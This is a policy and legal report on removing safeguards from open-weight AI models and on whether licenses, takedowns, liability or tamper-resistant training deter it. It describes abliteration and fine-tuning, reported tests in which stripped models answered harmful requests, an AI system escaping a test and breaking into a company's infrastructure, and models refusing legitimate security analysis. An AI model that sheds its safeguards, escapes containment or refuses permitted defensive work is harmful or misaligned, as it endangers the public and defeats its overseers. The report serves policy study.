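# Legal and Technical Deterrents Against Removing AI Safeguards: Complements or Substitutes?

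## What does it mean to remove a model's safeguards, and what might deter it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to what a user types. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a policy paper from a European think tank, says they "capture what the model has learned". Meta, Google and OpenAI have published open-weight models, as have the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it only through a website or a paid connection.

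AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists several good reasons to want open weights. An organization can run the model without sending data to a supplier, adapt it to its own tasks, and build on it knowing that nobody can change or withdraw it later. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. The institute also found that the leading open models trailed the best closed ones on hacking tasks by only four to seven months, so the safeguards on open models now restrict the use of hacking abilities that were recently at the frontier.

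A safeguard here is something inside the model that stops it from helping with harmful requests. The most common kind comes from refusal training. Workers show the model which requests to decline and how, according to the American broadcaster NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, and further training turns those examples into a general tendency to refuse such requests. This training usually leaves the model's knowledge in place, so a model that declines to discuss the lethal dose of a poison may still contain the answer. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did for its open-weight gpt-oss models, so that the model has less to reveal.

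### What a developer gives up at release

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases that show why a developer cannot fully withdraw a model after publishing its weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not replace every copy of gpt-oss-120b in this way, because that model was open-weight and people were downloading it more than three million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version or stop offering the old one, but existing copies would still work, and their holders could keep sharing them.

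Developers also lose monitoring when they release a model's weights. The developer of a closed model can see requests, check who its customers are, and ban accounts that break the rules. It can't do this when someone runs a downloaded model on a private machine, because no data is sent back. Developers of closed models also use filters, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. A developer can ship the same filters with an open-weight model, but Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable, because the user decides which programs to run. According to AISI, developers lose these options permanently on release.

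The remaining safeguards are those trained into the weights, which the user also has. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how well Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to stop a model from refusing. CAISI found it more resistant than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

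### How people take the safeguards out

Safety removal means changing a model so that its safeguards no longer work but its abilities remain. Unlike a jailbreak, which leaves the weights unchanged and has to be repeated in each conversation, removal is permanent and is included in every copy of the file. Whoever modifies the model can keep the resulting "stripped model" or post it online for others to use.

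One way to remove safeguards is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. If the examples reward compliance, the model refuses less. This can also happen by accident. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning that looked harmless brought out harmful behavior in models that had been fairly safe. A company that adapts a model for customer service may weaken its safeguards without meaning to, so a rule that treats every weakened model as evidence of bad intent could wrongly implicate that company.

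The other route, abliteration, edits the model's weights directly, without retraining, so that it stops refusing. A May 2026 client alert from the American law firm Akerman explains that refusal training tends to create a separate, identifiable pathway for refusing instead of spreading caution through everything the model computes. Someone who finds the pathway can remove it and leave most of the model intact. Researchers published the underlying work in 2024, and programmers have since packaged it into tools that people can use without understanding it.

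Neither route needs the developer's cooperation, and no known training method permanently blocks both. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a practical defense can at best make the work "sufficiently onerous". The value of such a defense therefore depends on how much work removing the safeguards takes, and for whom.

### What removal cost by 2026

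The Financial Times ran the best-known test and reported it on 25 May 2026, in an article that The Irish Times also published as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The Financial Times used Heretic, a free tool that automates abliteration, on Meta's Llama 3.3, which took less than ten minutes and required no specialist hardware. The altered model then responded on subjects the original had refused to discuss, including the toxicity of ricin. In further tests with Alice, an AI safety company, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with its safeguards removed answered a question about releasing chlorine gas in a crowded room, produced code for stealing credit card details and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse.

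The test shows how easily a model's refusals can be removed. It is much weaker evidence about harm, because a model that complies may still give a wrong answer or one that a search engine would have supplied.

Two other numbers from the report have been widely repeated. It said that more than 3,500 stripped models had been made with Heretic and that they had been downloaded 13 million times. Both numbers come from the tool's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who gave them to the newspaper and has an interest in the tool looking popular. The first is still plausible, because NPR reported over 6,000 abliterated models on a single website that month. The second is harder to interpret. One person may download dozens of models, and automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, so the number of people downloading them could be far lower than 13 million.

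Some retellings also make the hardware claim more specific than the newspaper did. Akerman, for example, told clients that the test needed "only a standard laptop". Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, did tell NPR that a laptop costing about $400 is enough, though that can hardly apply to the largest models.

In August 2026 Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, whose weights fill 141 files and need data-center hardware to run. In the Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The 100% came from an abliterated version, meaning one whose weights had been edited to suppress refusals. In *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) reports that making this version cost Anthropic about $4,400 in rented computing, and would cost an estimated $1,200 for a team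 that had done it before. The abliterated version refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for known browser bugs in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had held back from general release as too dangerous.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private, and Vonk points out that the findings suit it commercially. The cost figures still look credible, because outsiders also removed the model's safeguards quickly. Z.ai says it had held the weights back for two weeks to finish safety evaluation and hardening, but modified versions were online within days of release.

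| Model | Who removed the safeguards | Reported time or cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 (Meta) | Financial Times | Under 10 minutes, no specialist hardware |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | Heretic's creator | Done within 90 minutes of the model's release |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Anthropic | About $4,400; an estimated $1,200 for an experienced team |

Most people who want a model without safeguards don't need to remove them themselves, because somebody else already has. They can download such a model or buy access to one. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes a Palo Alto startup called Abliteration that openly sells a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards and advertises AI that "doesn't say no".

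The companies whose products were used in the Financial Times test did not dispute the result. Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and pointed to the safety evaluations it runs before release. Meta declined to comment, though a person close to the company said it does not release models it judges capable of catastrophic harm unless it finds sufficient mitigations. GitHub, the code-sharing website that hosts Heretic, said it bans direct support for unlawful attacks but permits source code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps the security community.

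### Why people do it

GitHub bases its answer on the fact that security work and attacks often require the same knowledge. Hugging Face, the largest website for publishing and downloading models, faced this problem in the summer of 2026, when an experimental OpenAI system escaped from a test and broke into its infrastructure. Its staff asked commercial American models to help them investigate. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that those models refused to analyze some of the malicious code, so the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model. The episode shows where some of the demand for models with their safeguards removed comes from, although an open-weight model has not necessarily had them removed. Brookings, the Washington think tank, concludes more generally that guardrails can make it impossible to use a model to find and patch security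 holes in other people's software.

Researchers face the same obstacle. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to people who study defense, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Police forces may want a model that will simulate a terrorist plot. Many ordinary users resent over-refusal, which is when a model declines innocent requests because they resemble harmful ones. Weidmann objects on principle to a "very small set of entities" deciding what is acceptable to ask, and told NPR that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would lock in their power.

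The evidence of harm is strongest for images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper's talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* attributes this to the software running offline on the offender's own device, where there is little chance for anyone to moderate content. For text models, the public evidence is mostly anecdotal. NPR describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to work out the explosives needed to destroy a building, and a member of a cybercrime forum who recommended Heretic to someone planning scam calls. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, worries less about the information than about the tone. Some abliterated models respond to a plan to build a bomb with cheerful encouragement,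 which could push an isolated person further.

Nobody knows what proportion of people who use stripped models are legitimate users and what proportion are malicious, because the privacy that attracts legitimate users also hides how the models are used. The files cannot be used to distinguish the two groups either, since a penetration tester and a fraudster can download the same stripped model. A measure that makes removal harder or forbids it therefore burdens both, while a penalty for fraud falls only on the fraudster.

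### Five deterrents

Four of the deterrents in use or under discussion are legal. A use-restricted license lets people use a model only if they avoid listed uses or changes, and anyone who breaks this condition risks losing permission and being sued. An acceptable-use policy is the developer's list of forbidden uses, usually included in the license or the terms of service. A takedown removes a model from a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face, either by the hub's own decision or after a legal notice. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the removal of a model marketed for cyberattacks from a site that still hosts thousands of stripped models. Liability makes people legally responsible for the harm a stripped model causes, whether they stripped it, shared it, used it or published the original.

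The technical deterrent is tamper-resistant training, which is meant to keep safeguards working after someone alters the model's weights, or at least to make removing them take more time, data and computing power.

Technical and legal deterrents act on a would-be remover at different times. Tamper-resistant training makes removal harder for everyone who attempts it. A license or liability rule threatens a penalty afterwards, which the remover faces only if somebody notices, identifies the person responsible, and sues or prosecutes. If removal takes ten minutes and is done in private, the penalty has to be either very large or fairly likely to be enforced before it changes many people's decisions.

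### Complements and substitutes

A door lock and a law against burglary both reduce break-ins. Economists would call them complements if each prevents more break-ins when the other is present, and substitutes if each prevents fewer.

Suppose a town with neither locks nor a burglary law would suffer 100 break-ins a year. Locks alone would prevent 30 of them, and the law alone would prevent 40. If locks and the law together prevent 90, then adding locks to a town that already has the law prevents 50 more break-ins, compared with 30 in a town without it, and the two are complements. If together they prevent only 50, adding locks prevents just 10 more, and the two are substitutes. If together they prevent exactly 70, neither changes how many break-ins the other prevents. Adding locks still helps when the two are substitutes, but a town that already has the law gets less for its money by buying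 them than a town without it.

Legal and technical deterrents could be complements or substitutes, as the example of burglary illustrates. A lock strengthens the law by delaying a burglar long enough for a neighbor to call the police and, if broken, by providing evidence that the intruder did not wander in by mistake. But the lock and the law may deter the same casual thieves and fail to deter the same determined professionals, in which case adding one to the other would prevent few additional burglaries.

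The comparison fails in one important respect, because a burglar has to defeat each door separately, whereas one person who strips a model can supply everyone who wants the result. Weidmann's own figures imply roughly 3,700 downloads for every model stripped with Heretic. Even if a deterrent discouraged 99 of every 100 people who considered stripping a popular model, the supply could be almost unchanged if the hundredth posted a copy.

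## What do model licenses and use policies forbid, and would a court uphold them?

Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model may violate its license. Many licenses ban harmful uses, such as writing malware or impersonating a real person. A few also ban removing safeguards, whatever the user does with the model afterwards.

Whether a license bans removing safeguards or only bans harmful uses determines who breaches it and when. If it bans only harmful uses, a hobbyist can remove a model's safeguards and test the result without breaching the license. A breach occurs only when somebody uses the model for a forbidden purpose. If the license bans removing safeguards, the hobbyist breaches it by making the edit, even if nobody ever uses the modified model.

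### Bans on harmful uses

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Princeton computer scientist Henderson and Stanford law professor Lemley compared the terms that the main AI developers attach to their models. One example is the 2022 license for the image generator Stable Diffusion, one of the "responsible AI licenses" (RAIL). Among many other things, it prohibits using the model to give medical advice.

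Meta's acceptable-use policy for its Llama 2 model has similar bans, covering violence and terrorism, harassment, impersonation, and practicing law or medicine without a license. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have comparable lists for their closed models. When the US government asked in 2024 whether open models could make areas such as healthcare and policing less fair, Meta cited its policy's ban on certain high-risk uses.

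The uses that licenses and policies forbid do not match what the safeguards block. Several developers restrict medical, financial or legal advice, but Henderson and Lemley report that models readily give it. A user can therefore break a use policy with an unmodified model. A security tester can also remove a model's safeguards and then use it only for work that the policy allows.

### Bans on removing safeguards

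In September 2024, Meta added a rule to its Llama 3.2 use policy that users may not "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures" or help others do so. The ban on helping others seems to cover publishing a tool that removes safeguards, or a copy of the model without them. The word "intentionally" protects companies that weaken a model's refusals by accident.

The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also publishes open-weight models, banned the removal of safeguards, softened the ban and then left it out of a new license, all within eighteen months. In its Open Model License of 14 June 2024, NVIDIA did not mention guardrails, its word for safeguards. It prohibited illegal uses, such as unlawful surveillance, and encouraged users to reduce harm to others. Users lost their rights under the license if they sued anyone over copyright or patent infringement by the model,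 but not if they removed its guardrails.

By 28 April 2025, NVIDIA had added a strict ban to its model license (NVIDIA, 2025). If users "bypass, disable, reduce the efficacy of, or circumvent" a safety guardrail in the model, their rights end automatically. NVIDIA does not have to warn them or go to court first, and the ban applies even if they meant no harm. The license does not define a safety guardrail, but it defines the model to include the learned weights, so trained refusals probably count. On that reading, a company could lose its license without noticing if its fine-tuning accidentally made the model refuse less.

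On 24 October, NVIDIA (2025) added an exception, so that rights ended only if the user removed a guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". A company could, for example, replace the built-in refusals with its own filter. It is less clear whether the exception covers a security firm that needs a model to write attack code. The firm could argue that limiting access to vetted employees is an appropriate guardrail for its work, and NVIDIA could answer that an access list is not substantially similar to a refusal. Someone who removes the guardrails and posts the model online without a replacement could not make the firm's argument.

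On 15 December, NVIDIA (2025) issued terms for its Nemotron models that contain neither the October license's guardrail clause nor the earlier requirement to follow the company's ethics terms. Unlike the earlier licenses, the Nemotron license is irrevocable, except that users still lose it if they sue over infringement. On 2 April, NVIDIA (2026) released a general Open Model Agreement with almost identical wording, so it doesn't ban removing guardrails either. Neither text mentions the October license, and models released under that license presumably keep its guardrail clause.

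NVIDIA gives no reason for the change in these documents. In all five texts, it kept the requirement that users cover the cost of claims other people bring against NVIDIA because of what the users did with the model.

### What the licenses of 2026 allow

Other Western developers were also loosening their terms. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, report that Google and Meta have switched to Apache 2.0, a standard software license that lets people use, change and share the material for almost any purpose if they keep the required notices. The MIT license, which many Chinese developers adopted in 2025, is shorter and similarly permissive. Neither license bans harmful uses or the removal of safeguards.

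Some leading Chinese developers have moved the other way, but mainly to control who makes money from their models. According to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology firm noze, Z.ai's license for the GLM-5.3 model repeats the MIT text almost word for word and expressly allows fine-tuning. It adds one condition for companies that sell access to AI models and have revenue above $10 billion over twelve months, counting their affiliates. They must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially.

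Z.ai could perhaps use that review to insist on safeguards, since it decides what the review covers. But the condition applies to only a few very large companies, and the startup Abliteration, with its stripped version of GLM-5.3, is presumably far below the threshold. A hobbyist who abliterates the model at home breaks no term of the license. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash is released under the plain MIT license, and by 2 September people had downloaded it 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 for the full model.

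Moonshot AI set a much lower threshold for Kimi K3. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) quotes a clause that requires companies selling access to models to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. For the previous generation, Kimi K2, Moonshot had asked only that very large products display the model's name. DeepSeek remained permissive. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports that DeepSeek released previews of its V4 models under the MIT license.

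| Developer and model | License | Notable condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Custom, close to MIT | Security review for model-hosting companies with revenue above $10 billion |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | No limits on use |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | Custom | Separate agreement for model-hosting companies with revenue above $20 million |
| DeepSeek, V4-Pro and V4-Flash previews | MIT | No limits on use |
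| MiniMax, M3 | Custom | Agreement required above a revenue threshold; some uses prohibited |
| Google and Meta, newer open models | Apache 2.0 | No limits on use |
| NVIDIA, models under the April 2026 agreement | Custom, permissive | License ends if the user sues over infringement |

License terms can change between versions. Z.ai, for example, used the MIT license up to GLM-5.2 and wrote its own for GLM-5.3. The developers of the permissively licensed models in the table have not banned safety removal, so a court would have no ban to enforce. Whether a court would enforce such a ban still matters for older models such as Llama 3.2, because people can keep using them and removing their safeguards for years, and for any developer considering a ban now.

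### Are model weights protected by copyright?

Ordinary software licenses are enforceable mostly because of copyright. Copying a program without permission is infringement, so the owner can permit copying on certain conditions and sue people who copy the program while breaking them. An American appeals court accepted this reasoning for open-source software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* in 2008. The reasoning applies only if the owner has a copyright, and Henderson and Lemley, writing about American law as of early 2025, think developers probably have none in their models' weights.

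Henderson and Lemley's main reason is that copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office refuses to register material that a machine produced without enough human creative control, and it compares a person who types a prompt to a client who gives instructions to an artist. Henderson and Lemley argue that training a model is similar, because developers choose the data and the training method but an automated process sets the billions of weights. Their second reason is that copyright does not cover processes or methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output.

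Courts have protected compiled software since the 1980s, even though, like model weights, it is a long string of numbers that no human wrote by hand. Henderson and Lemley distinguish the two because compiled software is a translation of code that a programmer wrote, while weights have no human-written original.

A developer might try to claim something other than the weights themselves:

- **The training data.** Developers mostly do not own it, and American law has no general right in databases. A creative selection of material can have its own copyright, but collecting whatever is available on the internet is hardly a creative selection.
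- **The software that runs the model.** This probably does have copyright protection. But users can run the same weights with other software, so they do not need the developer's.
- **Text planted in the model.** A developer could train a model to memorize text that the developer owns, then argue that anyone who copies the weights also copies the text. Henderson and Lemley doubt that a company would try this, because authors who are suing AI companies already argue that models contain copies of their books.

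The conclusion is a prediction, but a later ruling supports one of its premises. In March 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. That case concerned a picture that the applicant said a machine had made alone. A developer could argue that its own case is different because its employees made choices, especially in refusal training, where people decide which requests the model should decline and how.

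In November 2025, two European courts of first instance ruled on whether a model's weights copy other people's work. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a London court held that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of the photographs used in training. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorized. Neither ruling settled whether a developer owns its weights or can stop other people from copying or changing them.

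Even a developer with a valid copyright could not use it to enforce every license term. American courts allow an infringement claim only when someone breaks a condition connected to the rights that copyright gives an owner, such as copying and adapting. The owner can enforce other terms only through contract law, as ordinary promises. A ban on using the model to give medical advice looks like an ordinary promise, but a ban on removing safeguards is more likely to count as a copyright condition because it restricts how people may adapt the model.

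### Did the user agree to a contract?

Without copyright, a developer would have to rely on contract law, and a contract requires agreement. American courts require little to show agreement online. Henderson and Lemley cite a 2025 appeals court decision, *Chabolla v. ClassPass*, that distinguishes three situations. Courts enforce terms that the user has clicked to accept, but not terms that merely appear somewhere on a website. If a notice beside a button says that continuing means accepting the terms, enforcement depends on the details.

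People who download Llama from Meta's official page must click to accept the license, so Meta probably has a contract with them. Under NVIDIA's licenses, a person agrees to the terms by using the model, which is a weaker basis for a contract unless the download page also requires a click. Neither company has much of an argument against someone who downloads a copy that another user uploaded without the terms. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with the license changed or missing.

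### Does copyright law override the contract?

Even if a user clicked to accept the terms, a court may refuse to enforce the contract because of preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. In the United States, contract law is mostly state law and copyright law is federal. The Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, so a company cannot always use a contract to gain control that copyright law denies it.

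Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago reasoned that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright, because a contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas copyright binds everyone. Courts that follow this decision hardly ever find that copyright law overrides a contract.

The federal appeals court in New York took a stricter view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius ran a song lyrics website but did not own the lyrics, and it accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. The court threw out the contract claim because Genius was trying to control copying, which copyright law governs. Henderson and Lemley see a close parallel with a developer that uses contract terms to control weights or outputs in which it has no copyright. The developer's lack of copyright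 does not prevent preemption, because the Copyright Act can also override attempts to restrict things that it deliberately leaves unprotected.

A California judge reached a similar result on different grounds in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). The social media company X had sued a business that collected public posts from its site. Judge William Alsup rejected the claims because they would let X create a "private copyright system" for material it did not own, contrary to the purposes of federal law. Other courts do not have to follow this trial court decision, but if they do, it could threaten many AI terms.

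Henderson and Lemley think bans on using a model to build competing products are the least likely to hold up in court. They think bans on harmful uses have a better chance, because a rule against impersonation or malicious code protects privacy or public safety and has little to do with copying. They also think judges will be, and should be, more willing to uphold terms that protect the public.

It is harder to predict whether courts would enforce a ban on removing safeguards. Its public safety purpose should help it. But it works by restricting changes to the model, and Henderson and Lemley list limits on copying and modification among the terms that strict courts are most likely to strike down. Restricting modification therefore makes the ban plausible as a copyright condition but more vulnerable as a contract term. A developer would prefer to sue in a court that follows the Chicago decision,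 against someone who had clicked to accept the license. The outcome in other cases is very uncertain.

### People who got the model from someone else

A contract binds only those who agree to it, which is a serious limitation because most users of stripped models did not strip them themselves. If a hobbyist accepts Meta's terms, strips the safeguards from a Llama model and posts the result, Meta may have a claim against the hobbyist. It probably has no contract with the thousands of people who download the stripped copy from a hub. If Meta had a copyright in the weights, it could act against the downloaders too, because copyright applies even without an agreement.

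Developers try to bind later recipients by requiring users to pass the license on. NVIDIA's October 2025 license, for instance, requires anyone who distributes the model to include a copy of the agreement. That gives NVIDIA a claim against a distributor who leaves it out, but it does not by itself show that the next recipient accepted the terms. American courts have sometimes allowed restrictions on a particular object or piece of software to bind whoever acquires it later. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would help developers, because courts dislike restrictions on things that the party imposing them does not own.

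### What could a developer win?

A developer that overcame these obstacles would still have to show what it had lost. It gave the model away, so it cannot easily claim lost payments, and the victims of a scam or an attack are usually other people. Henderson and Lemley say it is not obvious what remedies AI companies could seek. A court might order the user to stop, but other people would still have their copies.

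Ending the user's license, as NVIDIA threatened to do in 2025, may achieve even less. A license is permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. If no copyright protects the weights, people do not need NVIDIA's permission to copy or change them, so losing the license has little effect on them.

Other areas of law do not fill the gap:

- **Computer hacking.** The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people do not break the federal hacking law merely by misusing information they were allowed to access. Someone who downloads an open-weight model already has lawful access to all of it. Some scholars have argued that getting past a trained refusal could count as unauthorized access, but Henderson and Lemley call this a stretch.
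- **Interference with property.** California's highest court requires damage to the property itself, and changing a downloaded copy does not damage the developer's computers.
- **Trade secrets.** A company cannot easily claim secrecy for weights that it has published, and the law permits people to study how a product works.

A developer might also invoke the law against breaking digital locks, but the Copyright Office's position is that bypassing a model's guardrails does not violate that law.

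Legislators could avoid several of these problems by writing the duty into a statute. California's AI Transparency Act does something similar for hidden markers that identify AI-generated content. Developers must require licensees to preserve a model's ability to add the markers. A developer that learns a licensee has removed that ability must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Because the statute imposes the duty to stop, that duty should not depend on who owns the weights. Henderson and Lemley doubt the requirement will do much for open-weight models, since they expect nobody to enforce the license term. They would rather have legislators ban harmful conduct directly, whatever model a person uses. In the United States, however, such bans could not cover some harmful speech that a private license could forbid, because the Constitution protects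 it.

### Why companies may comply anyway

A term can influence people even if a court would refuse to enforce it. Henderson and Lemley accept that corporate users may follow a license to avoid a long and expensive lawsuit, even one they would probably win. They have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms, and they cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan showing that people feel obliged to keep contracts that the law would not uphold. Uncertainty about preemption gives companies that operate across the United States another reason to comply, because they can't be sure which court would hear the case.

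Reactions to GLM-5.3's license suggest that businesses read these terms closely. noze concluded that the $10 billion condition would not apply to an ordinary Italian company, but still advised recording it in a compliance register. Brand and Lambert complained that the license does not define "affiliates", which they said creates uncertainty and discourages adoption. Neither reaction depended on a lawsuit by Z.ai. A company with a legal department would probably take a clear ban on removing safeguards at least as seriously, although commentary on one commercial clause is weak evidence for that.

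This influence falls mostly on organizations with reputations and assets to protect, and some of them have good reasons to remove safeguards. Llama 3.2's ban has no exception for good-faith research, and Henderson and Lemley warn that such terms can discourage researchers from testing a model's safety while failing to stop malicious users. NVIDIA's October 2025 exception would have helped a company that replaced one safeguard with another more than it would have helped a researcher who needed to study the model without any safeguards.

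## Have developers enforced their terms against people who remove safeguards?

Developers have enforced their terms mainly by closing accounts on their own services, which does not affect someone running a downloaded model. The best-known actions against people who copy or alter open-weight models are takedown notices Meta sent in 2023 and 2026. Only the 2026 notice concerned models whose safeguards had been removed, and neither effort is known to have led to a court ruling.

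### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Meta released its first LLaMA model in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. According to Wikipedia's *Llama (language model)*, people were soon sharing the weights through BitTorrent. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so no single company stores the file or can delete it.

Meta could still act against websites that made the leaked model easier to find. On 20 March 2023, its contractor OpSec Online sent GitHub a *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023). The contractor claimed that Meta owned the copyright in LLaMA and asked GitHub to cut off access to llama-dl, a project that helped people download the model, and to take "appropriate actions" against the account holder. It had also looked at a sample of the project's forks (copies made by other GitHub users) and said that most or all of them infringed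 in the same way. GitHub accepted this and applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

Meta also asked Hugging Face, in nearly the same words, to remove an online demonstration of LLaMA. Hugging Face handled this request more openly. In *Legal issue(s)*, osanseviero announced that the company was investigating and asked both Meta and the demonstration's owner to explain themselves publicly, but neither did so in that thread.

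A single letter therefore disabled 403 repositories, but llama-dl was only one way to get the weights. The BitTorrent copies had no host that Meta could send a notice to. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 under a license that let almost anyone download it and use it commercially, so people had less reason to look for the leaked model.

The episode shows little about how Meta would treat people who remove safeguards. Meta objected to people distributing the first LLaMA without permission. That model had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so it had no refusals to remove.

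The notices also worked without anyone testing Meta's claim to own the weights, which Henderson and Lemley think would probably fail in court. American law protects a website from liability for its users' copyright infringement if it removes the material promptly after a valid notice, so most websites comply. A lawsuit would have forced Meta to defend the claim, which might have been awkward because authors were suing Meta for training its models on their books. A Business Insider report, summarized in Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, accused Meta of using copyright to protect its model while arguing against copyright law for everyone else.

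### Why no developer had sued by 2025

Two years after the leak, Henderson and Lemley found that no developer had asked a court for damages or an injunction to enforce its AI terms. The only enforcement they found was that developers had suspended some accounts.

Developers had opportunities to enforce their terms. Henderson and Lemley call image generators "perfect test cases", because licenses for models such as Stable Diffusion prohibit harassment and people were openly using modified versions to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Public authorities did act, and their cases did not require a developer to enforce its license. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney used California's business laws to sue the owners of websites that offered nonconsensual sexual images, and prosecutors elsewhere brought criminal cases over AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

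Transformer's 2024 article *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* argued that Meta's use policy had not stopped people from using the company's models for many illegal and harmful purposes.

Henderson and Lemley are not convinced that cost explains the lack of lawsuits. Some of these developers are among the largest companies in the world, some lawyers would probably take the most serious cases for free, and courts could order the losing side to pay legal fees. Henderson and Lemley give more weight to the risk that developers would lose. Losing would be worse for a developer than never suing, because every other user would learn that they can ignore the terms.

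Developers may also have little to gain from suing, and a lawsuit against a hobbyist or a researcher could bring bad publicity. But in January 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training a rival model on its outputs, which would have harmed OpenAI's business. Henderson and Lemley still knew of no lawsuit to enforce the terms, although the dispute was very recent when they wrote. This suggests that low stakes and bad publicity are only part of the explanation.

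Their finding appears to hold for open-weight models as of December 2026. There appears to be no publicly known lawsuit by a developer against someone for removing an open-weight model's safeguards. Meta's 2026 notice comes closest, but it was a demand for removal, not a court filing.

### Meta's notice to the Heretic project

In May 2026, the project behind Heretic, the free tool that automates abliteration, announced that it had received a legal notice from Meta. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of the project's statement on Reddit, reports that the notice came from a service provider representing Meta. Meta had also used a contractor in 2023. The notice arrived by email, according to another summary, AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*.

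The project complied, removing all its modified versions of Meta's Llama models from every model repository it controlled, but its tone was mocking. It said it was "recanting" and congratulated Llama on ranking among the 200 best language models, behind 168 models from 23 competitors. It promised to help keep AI "controlled by those who have always known what is best for humanity". It also pointed out that Meta itself faced lawsuits and investigations over how it had made Llama.

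Neither side appears to have published the notice, so Meta's legal grounds are unknown. Meta could have claimed copyright, as it did in 2023, or made a trademark complaint about the use of the Llama name. It could also have relied on the ban on removing safeguards in its newer use policies. If the complaint was about the name, the project could perhaps have kept the models online by renaming them. A complaint based on the ban would apply whatever the models were called, and it would be the first known attempt by a developer to enforce such a ban.

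The evidence for the notice is also thin. Techyon and AI-RADAR both summarize the same statement, so they do not confirm each other. The Financial Times article on Heretic, which The Irish Times also published on 25 May, does not mention a notice, and Meta declined to comment for it. The project's account is still believable, because other users could have checked whether the Llama models had disappeared and would probably have objected if the models were still there.

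If the account is accurate, Meta got what it asked for quickly and without a lawsuit. But the removal covered only the repositories that the project controlled, not the models that other people had made with Heretic and uploaded to their own accounts. The tool also stayed online, where the Financial Times described it as available on GitHub, so anyone could still use it to make new models.

### How the project prepared for further removals

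The project responded by making itself harder to shut down. It set up an official copy of its code on Codeberg, a code-sharing website based in Germany, and said it was working on ways to keep its models available without relying on any single provider.

In a plan from the same month, the Heretic Project graded its own weak points. It opened by saying that it "is under attack" and blamed authoritarian attitudes toward AI around the world, but did not name Meta. The main copy of the code was on GitHub, an American site. The German copy was read-only, so people could download the code there but not collaborate on it. The models were more vulnerable because nearly all of them were on Hugging Face, though a few people had uploaded some to ModelScope, a Chinese model hub. The project's discussions took place on GitHub and Discord, both American.

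The project and its supporters then began to fix these problems:

- **Code.** The project published its official releases through IPFS, a network in which volunteers store copies of a file and anyone can request it by a code calculated from its contents. A supporter pointed out that Software Heritage, an archive of source code, already had copies too.
- **Discussion.** The project opened a group on Matrix, a chat network that does not depend on one company's servers.
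- **Models.** The project wanted more places to store them, but this was harder than storing the code.

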